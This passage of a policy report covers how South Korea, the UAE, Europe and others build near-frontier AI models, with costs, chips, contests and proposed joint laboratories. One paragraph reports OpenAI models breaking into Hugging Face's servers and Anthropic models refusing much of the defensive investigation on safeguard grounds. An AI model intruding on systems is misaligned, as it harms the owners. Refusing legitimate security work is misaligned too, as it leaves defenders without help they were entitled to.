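Naver lost its place in the second dispute. NC AI was eliminated for finishing last in the first round, which LG won, but the ministry also disqualified Naver because its model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into numbers for the language model to process. Kan and colleagues write that the ministry settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule let teams copy a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from fresh starting values. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

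The rule is a sensible test of whether a team can build a whole model. It does much less to protect the country from a cut-off, because Naver already had its own copies of the encoders and every team trained on American chips.

### The best model goes out

Motif joined in February to fill the vacancy. It had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. At an assumed $5 per B200-hour, $15 million buys three million hours, which 768 chips would supply in a little over five months. The total would be about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the upper limit Kaplan gives for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

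On 18 August, the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif 3 was 10 to 16 points ahead of its rivals on the Intelligence Index, but the gap between the best and worst teams in the contest's benchmark category was only 4 points. The gap was 5 points in the user tests and 2.4 in the expert reviews. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both, so it gained at most 4 points on any rival from benchmarks and lost up to 7.4 in the other two categories.

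The user panel was small, with 49 AI professionals and 184 members of the public, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Users also knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the famous companies. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done less well on usability. Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom had supplied one for defence use. Selecting on usability and deployment is reasonable for finding a supplier for Korean factories and ministries, but strange if the aim is to catch up with Anthropic. Kan and colleagues accept that Motif may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, but still find its last place baffling. They warn that the company may now have to leave South Korea to raise money.

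### A second, larger project

By then the ministry had doubts about the contest itself. Motif 3 scored 47 points, about three-quarters of the top score of 63, which went to a Claude Opus model. Money Today calculated that the 95% target would have required more than 57. In October, the ministry announced a separate frontier project with ₩4.7 trillion (about $3.5 billion) of government equity investment. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that ₩3.9 trillion is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. Companies have to match the government's investment.

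That comes to about $290,000 a chip, so the sum presumably also covers buildings, power and running costs. If each chip does five times the work of an H100, 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The project's stated aim of competing with the leading Chinese open models is more modest than its name suggests.

The project depends on the 2027 budget, which parliament was due to vote on in December. According to iFeng's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), the ministry could choose a developer as early as February, and work would start in March. The original contest continues and is also due to name two finalists in February, but it will shift its focus to industry-specific models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two professors who doubt the arrangement. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University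 expects companies and public bodies to ignore the contest's models if the frontier project succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

### Falcon and K2

Abu Dhabi was early to build large models. In September 2023, its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. TII trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the estimate for Sarvam 105B, which was released more than two years later, and almost a fifth of the compute for GPT-4.

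TII has since turned to small models. Its October 2026 release included Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to Al-Ittihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). A model of that size can be useful in a government office, but it doesn't compete with Claude or Kimi.

The Emirates' attempt to keep up now comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. In December, the university published a base model it had trained from scratch. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes this model as approaching the performance of a Qwen model released that spring. In January 2026, the university released K2 Think V2, which is built on its own base model.

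K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It scored 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). MBZUAI (2026) announced that it was publishing the training data and code as well as the weights, which would let outsiders reproduce the model. But according to the model card, the data and training code would follow later.

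On the tests listed in IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, the largest model is strongest at tasks with tools. It beats both American open models in the comparison on most tests, but scores only 8.6% on hard physics problems, against 20.9% for China's GLM-5.2. On professional tasks, it has a rating of 1,441 and Claude Sonnet 5 has 1,584. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, which convert into an expected win rate:

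1 / (1 + 10^((1,584 − 1,441) / 400)) ≈ 0.30

A judge would therefore prefer K2 Horizon's work about 30% of the time.

### How far behind they are

Motif 3's score of 47 is hard to compare with earlier models' scores because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 48 on the January edition. If the editions were equally hard, Motif 3 was about eight months behind Gemini 3 Pro when Motif 3 came out in July.

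Index scores from early June and August are probably not directly comparable. MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 54.7 in early June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). K2 Horizon is about equally good, since IFM's model card shows it ahead on five of the index's ten measures and behind on the other five, but it scored only 47 on the edition used in August. This suggests that 47 points in August were worth about 55 in early June, a level that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in February 2026. By this estimate, Motif 3's lag is five months.

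The top score rose by nearly two points a month between December and June, and that rate can be used to roughly estimate the weaker models' lag too. Kim (2026) reported the scores of the four Korean entries.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Index score | Estimated lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 314 billion | 47 | 5–8 months |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | 375 billion | 47 | 7–10 months |
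| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 11–14 months |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 12–15 months |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG | 750 billion | 31 | 14–17 months |

Motif 3 and K2 Horizon were frontier-adjacent at release. The three models still in the Korean contest were at or beyond the one-year limit. The largest of the three scored lowest, although LG's Lim Woo-hyung said making K-EXAONE much bigger was unavoidable for a company that wants to compete with frontier models (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Upstage also has a better model outside the contest, Solar Pro 4, which scored 42 points.

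Neither country leads among open-weight models. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index with only 27 billion parameters, which astonished Willison (2026). On 4 September, Artificial Analysis made the index harder again and gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't train for. K2 Horizon later scored 31 on the revised index, above the median of 18 for comparable open models, so this isn't a decline.

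Korean officials often cite another measure, Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used it to count 50 notable American models from 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 Korean. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that Stanford agreed to raise the Korean figure to eight after a request from the Korean ministry. All five first-round contest models are among the eight, and Epoch AI has since added the four from the second round.

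A model can qualify as notable for reasons such as a record on a recognised benchmark, wide use, many citations or historical importance, even if it is not close to the best general-purpose model. K-EXAONE 2.0 is on the list with half the top index score. The count shows how many serious developers a country has. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) likewise attributes South Korea's third place in Artificial Analysis's ranking to the number of competitive Korean companies rather than to any one model.

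### What memory chips buy

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of this memory. Nvidia can't ship its best chips without the memory, so the company has good reason to treat Korean customers well.

The industry also brings in money. The president has promised ₩21.3 trillion (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, on top of the frontier project (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). Korean companies have announced data centres worth $919 billion, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to rent much of this capacity, but Korean developers could use more of it if access to American models worsened.

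Memory gives South Korea less bargaining power than its market share suggests. The country has no processor that can replace Nvidia's for large training runs, and the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI are well behind. Withholding memory would hurt SK Hynix at least as much as Nvidia. Kan and colleagues think Nvidia has probably used its deals with the wider SK Group to get memory on favourable terms. If so, SK Hynix is helping to pay for its sister company's access to chips. Nvidia has not publicly guaranteed any number of chips in return. American export controls also apply to Korean factories, and since December 2024 they have restricted sales of this memory to China.

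Ties to a memory chip maker have not led to better models so far. SK Telecom belongs to the same group as the chip maker SK Hynix, but its A.X K2 scored 12 points lower than the model from a startup with no memory business.

### Five gigawatts, mostly for American companies

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough to run 2.5 million chips at two kilowatts each. At Huang's price per gigawatt, the campus would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. The UAE's reported investment in AI since 2024 is about $148 billion, and not all of it pays for capacity at home, because the state-backed investor MGX has also bought shares in American developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

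G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building the campus. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported in May 2025, the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share alone would be plenty for training, since 100,000 H100-class chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

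Since 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates, partly because officials feared that China would get the chips or use them remotely. G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It sold those shares and agreed to remove the Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. Both governments backed that deal with security assurances, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board.

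In the 2025 agreement, the Emirates went further, promising to bring their security rules closer to Washington's, prevent diversion of the chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Licences still took months. The Commerce Department first approved chips for American companies operating in the Emirates, and only in November 2025 allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. With 35,000 GB300s, G42 could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under six weeks. The published terms cover hardware, investment and who can use the chips, and don't appear to stop Emirati developers from using Chinese open-weight models.

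Saudi Arabia has taken the same route through HUMAIN, a company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. HUMAIN received permission to buy 35,000 chips at the same time as G42, and its chief executive had promised not to buy from Huawei. It also offers an Arabic model, ALLaM, but it mainly plans to rent out data centres.

### What limited each country

In South Korea, the ministry made two mistakes. It split a small budget between several teams, and then gave up its strongest one. The government had the money to spend more, since the whole contest cost about 2% of what it plans to spend on AI, chips and data centres in 2027. Export permission wasn't the obstacle either, because Korean buyers generally don't need a licence for Nvidia's chips. The frontier project may correct the mistake of splitting the budget.

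Until November 2025, the main limit in the Emirates was getting licences to buy chips. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon ten months later but didn't say in its launch statement which chips it had used, so the effect of the new licences is unclear. Skilled people are now probably harder to find than chips. The Institute of Foundation Models has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, so it can hire researchers who don't want to move to the Gulf. Any government with enough money could do the same, but it would have to outbid American companies in the cities where they are based.

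Woodward and Rogoyski's pessimism still holds for the frontier itself, but Motif 3 suggests that a model less than a year behind can be surprisingly cheap to build. It cost $15 million. India's computing subsidies for model builders would cover that seven times, Brazil's planned supercomputer would cost eleven times as much, and Indosat could pay it with 5% of a year's profit.

The experience behind it is harder to buy. Motif grew out of Moreh, a company that writes software for AI clusters. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A country starting now would need several years to build a similar pool of engineers. It could copy parts of the contest much sooner, such as buying training data once for all teams to share, requiring open weights and moving chips to the teams that do best. It should probably give benchmarks more weight than the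 Korean ministry did and hide the developers' names from the models' testers.

Other countries can also get American permission if they accept similar terms. India, which already belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, might find those terms tolerable. Brazil has a partnership with Huawei and would have to reverse its current policy to accept them.

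## Joint projects to share the cost of a frontier model

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each paid for their own models. Companies and governments in Europe, Canada and Japan have begun to pool money, staff and computing power, and some analysts want them to build a frontier laboratory together.

### Mistral and its American chips

Mistral has the strongest model of these projects. On 29 October 2026, it published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months. If each chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, the training run used at most about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of Kaplan's ceiling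 for most of the 2026 Claude models. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $27 million.

*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) gives Mistral's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. An early version of Large 4 scored 28%. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning, it scored 41%, the same as China's GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Large 4 is very likely frontier-adjacent, because it matched GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind the best closed models on security tests. It may be expensive to run, though, since Artificial Analysis found that the early version cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

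In September, Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and investors also included Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Some of the money is public, since one co-leader was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The Decoder reports that Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in February and that the company wanted to reach $1 billion by the end of the year.

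Most of what Mistral needs to buy is American. In March, it borrowed $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*), which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A multibillion-dollar commitment from Microsoft will support Mistral's expansion (Telecompaper, *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*). Some of Mistral's services still run on American companies' servers (The Decoder).

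Mistral also plans up to one gigawatt of European computing capacity by 2030. At Huang's prices, a gigawatt would cost more than twice what the company is worth. Five European organisations have agreed to buy some of the capacity for about five years, with no early exit, although almost none of it existed when they signed. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) cautions that these orders are weak evidence of demand. One buyer, ASML, is also a Mistral shareholder, and another, Caisse des Dépôts, belongs to the French state.

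### Mergers, consortia and gigafactories

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, describes the deal as the kind of consolidation to expect when smaller developers struggle to compete with American ones. Canada and Germany have also formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance. This kind of cooperation could bring the merged company government customers in both countries, but training a larger model would still require chips that neither country makes.

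Japan's Noetra has more hardware and a narrower aim, which is to develop models for robots and factories. It has 44 investors, including MUFG Bank, and its research partners include Sony, SoftBank and Honda, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each does five times the work of an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. But Noetra doesn't expect its first main model, which will handle several kinds of data, until around fiscal year 2028, and its robotics model is due two years later.

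The European Union is subsidising data centres rather than a particular model. In February 2025, it announced a €200 billion investment plan that included €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites. About half of the money would come from the EU budget and the rest from national governments. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk, although the total with private investment would be €30 billion, more than the original €20 billion.

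€30 billion split across seven sites is about $5 billion each, enough for 40,000 to 50,000 chips at Huang's prices. A developer with exclusive use of one site could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The first sites should open around mid-2028, more than three years after the announcement.

### A frontier laboratory for $500 billion

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, proposes a much more ambitious project in *The Moonshot* (2026). Allied democracies would build a joint frontier laboratory, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years.

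Leicht had previously advised against such projects. In *Import Imperatives*, he argued that middle powers should sign long-term contracts with several American developers and keep some secure computing at home. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) wanted them to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht had thought that an exporting country could cut off access completely, but that doing so would ruin its credibility. Washington then did so in June over a domestic security concern, apparently without much thought for its allies.

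Leicht still prefers access deals. He estimated the cost of the laboratory for a world in which the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages and the United States can't be trusted to share them. If both are true, he argues, owning a frontier model is the only real protection. He says readers can treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan could never work.

| What the money buys | Leicht's estimate |
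| --- | --- |
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Existing AI companies, including their staff and technology | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

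The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht says his chip and data-centre numbers could be far off, but he expects them to be the right order of magnitude. The price per chip, $92,000 to $100,000, is close to Huang's.

The number of chips is harder to justify, because three million could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten hours. But Leicht based the number on the assumption that the project would need about as much computing as one leading American laboratory had scheduled, not on the needs of a training run. He assumed that less of it would go to customers and more to experiments and AI agents that do research. Kaplan's figure for final training runs suggests that a smaller project might be possible, though nobody outside the leading laboratories has the data to say how much smaller.

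Leicht's budget also looks too high for researchers and too low for acquisitions. He allots $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to less than $5 billion. He expected $25 billion to buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI industry, but by September Mistral alone was worth about that much.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likely founding members. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would risk their security ties with Washington. Governments would provide most of the money and own the laboratory, with limits on withdrawing their shares to make leaving difficult. A small group of leading researchers would run it like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the laboratory, but the czars would have no role in technical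 decisions.

The founding members could afford the laboratory. Their combined GDP is roughly $25 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of it. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to under 0.4%. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the laboratory's four-year budget in less than nine months.

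Leicht nevertheless thinks the project is unlikely. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, he said that probably no treasury would agree to fund its share. The laboratory would have no clear customers at first, and American pressure or a change of government at home could stop it. He also estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost, which would bring it to about $600 billion by December.

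### The case for a model that isn't the best

Leicht sees little strategic value in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the US keeps the best models to itself, a follower can't distil or even study them, and being a few months behind offers little protection. In his view, a country is better off importing the models if the US keeps selling them.

*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends that governments keep buying the best American models, but also fund national laboratories whose models would always be available as a fallback. Those laboratories could later merge. The essay compares them to POSCO, the South Korean steel company that the World Bank advised against in 1969 and praised as the world's most efficient producer in 1981. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because Japanese steelmakers supplied much of POSCO's technology,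 and no leading AI laboratory has offered a middle power similar help.

The June cut-off fits neither of Leicht's two cases, because it was partial and temporary. A good substitute is most useful in that kind of disruption. In July, a weaker model also proved more useful than stronger ones when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI models. Its staff first tried Anthropic's models, but Nolan reports that these refused much of the work because of their safeguards, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

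Large 4 now gives Europe such a fallback without relying on a Chinese developer. Leicht's argument is stronger for the most sensitive uses. If an attacker has a model like Mythos 5, a power company defending itself with a model seven months older may fail to stop the attack.

### Pooled training, an American-led project and industrial AI

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that countries share only the training of a model, then each run it on their own computers. They could begin with machines they already have, such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips. If each chip performs as well as an H100, Jupiter could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but the scientists who use it now would have to stop using it. The essay also assumes that Europe's gigafactories will open by 2027,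 which is no longer realistic.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led AI project similar to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the cost and received different levels of access and technology depending on how much they contributed. The project would bring together allied governments and American companies, and its main computing clusters would be in the United States. Washington would make the final decisions after consulting the others.

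Belfield expected training runs to become so expensive that even the largest companies might need partners. He projected that a run of 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a thousandth of that, and American companies still find hundreds of billions of dollars a year without partners. The US government therefore has less reason to want its allies' money than he assumed, although it still needs their chip-making equipment and memory chips.

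Under the Brookings plan, Europe, Japan and South Korea would build AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories instead of trying to match the best general-purpose models. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The partners would adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where that was safe and cheap. Public bodies would be the first customers. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year, 200 times the public money in the gigafactory tender, so even a small share of that spending would help. The plan would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings thinks the most plausible funding sources could provide only tens of billions.

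### Chips and Washington's likely response

All of these projects would depend on American chips, but Leicht's laboratory would need over 100 times as many as Noetra. Mistral trained Large 4 on chips it already had, so a new export restriction would slow its next model, but it would still have Large 4. A frontier laboratory would have to keep buying chips for years, and the US government could decide to restrict sales during that time.

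Leicht expects the United States to object, since it would be strange to block exports of Fable 5 and then supply the chips for a foreign equivalent. Washington could also threaten tariffs, cut intelligence cooperation, or restrict access to the American coding agents that the laboratory would need until it had its own.

His answer is a "coercion shield": if Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold the chip-making machines, materials and memory that American companies need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for a settlement. But without South Korea's memory and Japan's materials, the threat would depend largely on ASML's machines, and American export rules already cover some foreign-made chip equipment because it uses American technology. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that such a threat works only if the countries making it can survive the retaliation.

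Brookings would avoid making the threat. It expects Washington to react even to an industrial project, perhaps with licence conditions on chips or pressure through security ties. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and presenting the project as a way to strengthen shared supply chains, including through Pax Silica. This strategy is more believable for countries that rely on American troops, and Washington would have less reason to object to railway software than to a rival to Claude.

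Belfield's plan avoids the chip problem by including the United States, but the United States could again cut off its allies. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists during the Second World War, and afterwards the United States stopped sharing its nuclear weapons work with them. Belfield mentions a partial remedy, sending the finished model's weights to licensed organisations in each member country, and the allies should insist on it before they pay.

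### Sites, decisions and staff

Governments that pay for a project usually want part of it at home. Partly for this reason, Leicht would spread the offices and data centres across several countries. That might win political support, but it could also repeat the gigafactory programme's mistake of dividing a limited budget between many sites. The OECD.AI essay suggests that supercomputers in different countries could train a model together without moving their data. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. His plan would put the clusters in the United States, but European parliaments might find that hard to fund.

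Europe also makes decisions slowly. The Commission opened the tender for the gigafactories 17 months after announcing them. By Leicht's rule, a delay that long would add more than $280 billion to the price of his laboratory. Large changes to the EU's budget and revenue need unanimity, and Brookings expects court challenges to any new joint borrowing. The Brookings plan would let a supermajority of members approve major spending, and would start with a few governments and companies around Noetra. But Leicht points out that Germany built gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. June's cut-off apparently didn't create the same urgency, since no government has adopted his plan in the six months since.

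Hiring may be easier for the smaller projects. Leicht wants about 3,000 technical staff, mostly from the leading laboratories, and budgets $40 billion for them, or over $3 million per person a year. He wants their knowledge of the laboratories' secret methods, and warns that acquiring it will get harder as the laboratories share less internally. Mistral built Large 4 with a science team of about 300. The OECD.AI essay says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for California years ago. Belfield's project would have a different hiring problem, because keeping out foreign spies could require intrusive vetting and windowless offices. The Brookings plan could draw on engineers who already work for Japanese and European manufacturers.

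### Terms for India, Brazil and Indonesia

None of the proposals includes India, Brazil or Indonesia as a founding member. Belfield's list of allies leaves out all three. Leicht would let other middle powers pay for guaranteed access one level below that of full members, without full voting rights. Brookings names India as a possible later member, but not Brazil or Indonesia. Its proposal would give each country rights in proportion to its contributions, which could include energy, data or purchasing commitments as well as money.

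India would have the most to offer, with its engineers and large market. Brazil has clean electricity, and the Brookings rules would let it keep working with Chinese companies as long as this didn't endanger the coalition's security. Its partnership with Huawei might not meet that condition. Brazil and Indonesia would be awkward places for the project's data centres, because they need American licences for advanced chips under the November rule.

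Full membership would cost India about $20 billion a year if it paid the same 0.5% of GDP as Leicht's founding members. That is a hundred times the annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission. India might be able to afford a lower-tier subscription of $1 billion, but the same money would pay for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at home. The subscription would also leave India dependent on a foreign laboratory, whose members could cut it off as Washington did.

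India should therefore ask for a copy of the weights to run on its own chips, rather than access to a service in Europe. A joint laboratory might refuse, since its members would be paying for a strategic advantage. All three countries can already download Large 4 under Mistral's licence, so the laboratory would have to offer them something clearly better.

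## How long each country can keep pace

Motif 3, K2 Horizon and Mistral's Large 4 were near the frontier when they came out. To stay there, a country has to keep catching up with companies that have far more money and chips.

Even China finds it hard to keep pace with the frontier. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so China would also have failed the one-year test when the gap was widest.

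### What each country has

The table uses the best documented model from each country. The figure for K2 Horizon's training compute assumes 20 trillion training tokens.

| | India | Brazil | Indonesia | South Korea | UAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Sarvam 105B | Sabiá-4 | Sahabat-AI 70B | Motif 3 | K2 Horizon |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^23 | Undisclosed, foreign base | Undisclosed, foreign base | About 10^25, with experiments | About 3 × 10^24 |
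| Lag at release | Over 10 months | About a year, in Portuguese | Over a year | 5–8 months | 7–10 months |
| Lag in December 2026 | About 20 months | About 22 months | Over 30 months | 10–12 months | 10–13 months |
| Money committed | $1 billion over five years | $4 billion over five years, over half of it loans | No disclosed sum for models | $350 million, plus $3.5 billion planned | About $148 billion, mostly not for models |
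| Chips | 38,000 across 14 suppliers | Up to 4,200, in 2028 or 2029 | Indosat's H100 cluster | About 1,000 per contest team, 10,000 more planned | 35,000 licensed for G42 |
| Data | 12–16 trillion tokens, little in smaller languages | Plenty of Portuguese and legal text | Little in regional languages | $45 million of shared data | Own training set, publication promised |
| Researchers | Many, but many leave | Small teams | Few with experience of large runs | Several experienced teams | Recruited worldwide |
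| Paying customers | Sarvam earned $4.5 million last year | Mainly legal work | No business case yet | Large companies, a web portal and defence | Few, since K2 is free |

India has plenty of chips in total, but its first shortage is of large linked clusters, which no developer there can use for months at a time. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 Blackwell chips, while Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800.

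Brazil's most immediate shortage is of people who have trained a large model, and it has no team comparable to Motif's. The delay to the supercomputer matters less, because a developer can rent chips, as Maritaca did from Google.

Nobody in Indonesia has a good enough reason to pay for a large training run, because even Sahabat-AI, which is much cheaper, has no business case. If the government paid, Indonesia would then run short of engineers, since GoTo relies on AI Singapore for part of the work on Sahabat-AI.

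South Korea has the engineers, but its teams will be short of chips until the frontier project delivers them. The United Arab Emirates has money and chip licences, so its tightest constraint is probably a shortage of researchers.

### The cost of staying one year behind

Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, a follower can match that run a year later for about $83 million. The follower then has to match the next run, which will probably cost more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

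| Frontier run to match, one year later | Frontier spending stays flat | Doubles each year | Grows 3.5-fold each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | $83 million | $83 million | $83 million |
| Next year's | $83 million | $167 million | $292 million |
| The year after that | $83 million | $333 million | $1.02 billion |

If frontier spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower always pays 1/(6*g*) of what the leader is spending on a run at that moment. At 3.5-fold growth, that is about 5%, and the follower's spending also has to grow 3.5-fold each year.

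Few governments can raise a budget 3.5-fold every year. With a constant budget, a country's lag grows each year by this fraction of a year:

ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln 6)

A country that never raises its budget would fall about five months further behind each year if frontier spending grows 3.5-fold annually, a little over three months if it doubles, and no further if it stays flat. If the country starts six months behind, it would fail the one-year test in a little over a year with 3.5-fold growth and in nearly two years with doubling.

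The starting price of $500 million is probably too high for most current models. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations implies a price of about $200 million, which would cut every cost in the table by 60%. Mistral and Motif paid even less than the formula predicts for models that were well under a year behind the frontier.

However, comparing just two models can make the compute needed for training seem to fall faster than it does. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B 16 days after xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the Qwen model scored within two points of Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the training compute. Training methods did not improve a hundredfold in 16 days, so either xAI used far more compute than it needed or the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is wrong. The sixfold figure is more reliable because it comes from many models and benchmarks on a single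 scale.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a follower can learn the leaders' newer methods within a year. Some methods become public in papers and open models, but companies keep others secret. When METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied AI research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

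Also, some methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, developers with small budgets gain less than sixfold a year, which would hurt Sarvam more than Motif.

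Experiments, data and staff can cost more than the final run. If they cost four times as much, the total rises from $83 million to more than $400 million, and from $1.02 billion to more than $5 billion, which is well above what South Korea's government plans to invest in its frontier project. The fourfold multiplier is an assumption, since laboratories rarely publish the breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company divides its compute, which would allow better estimates.

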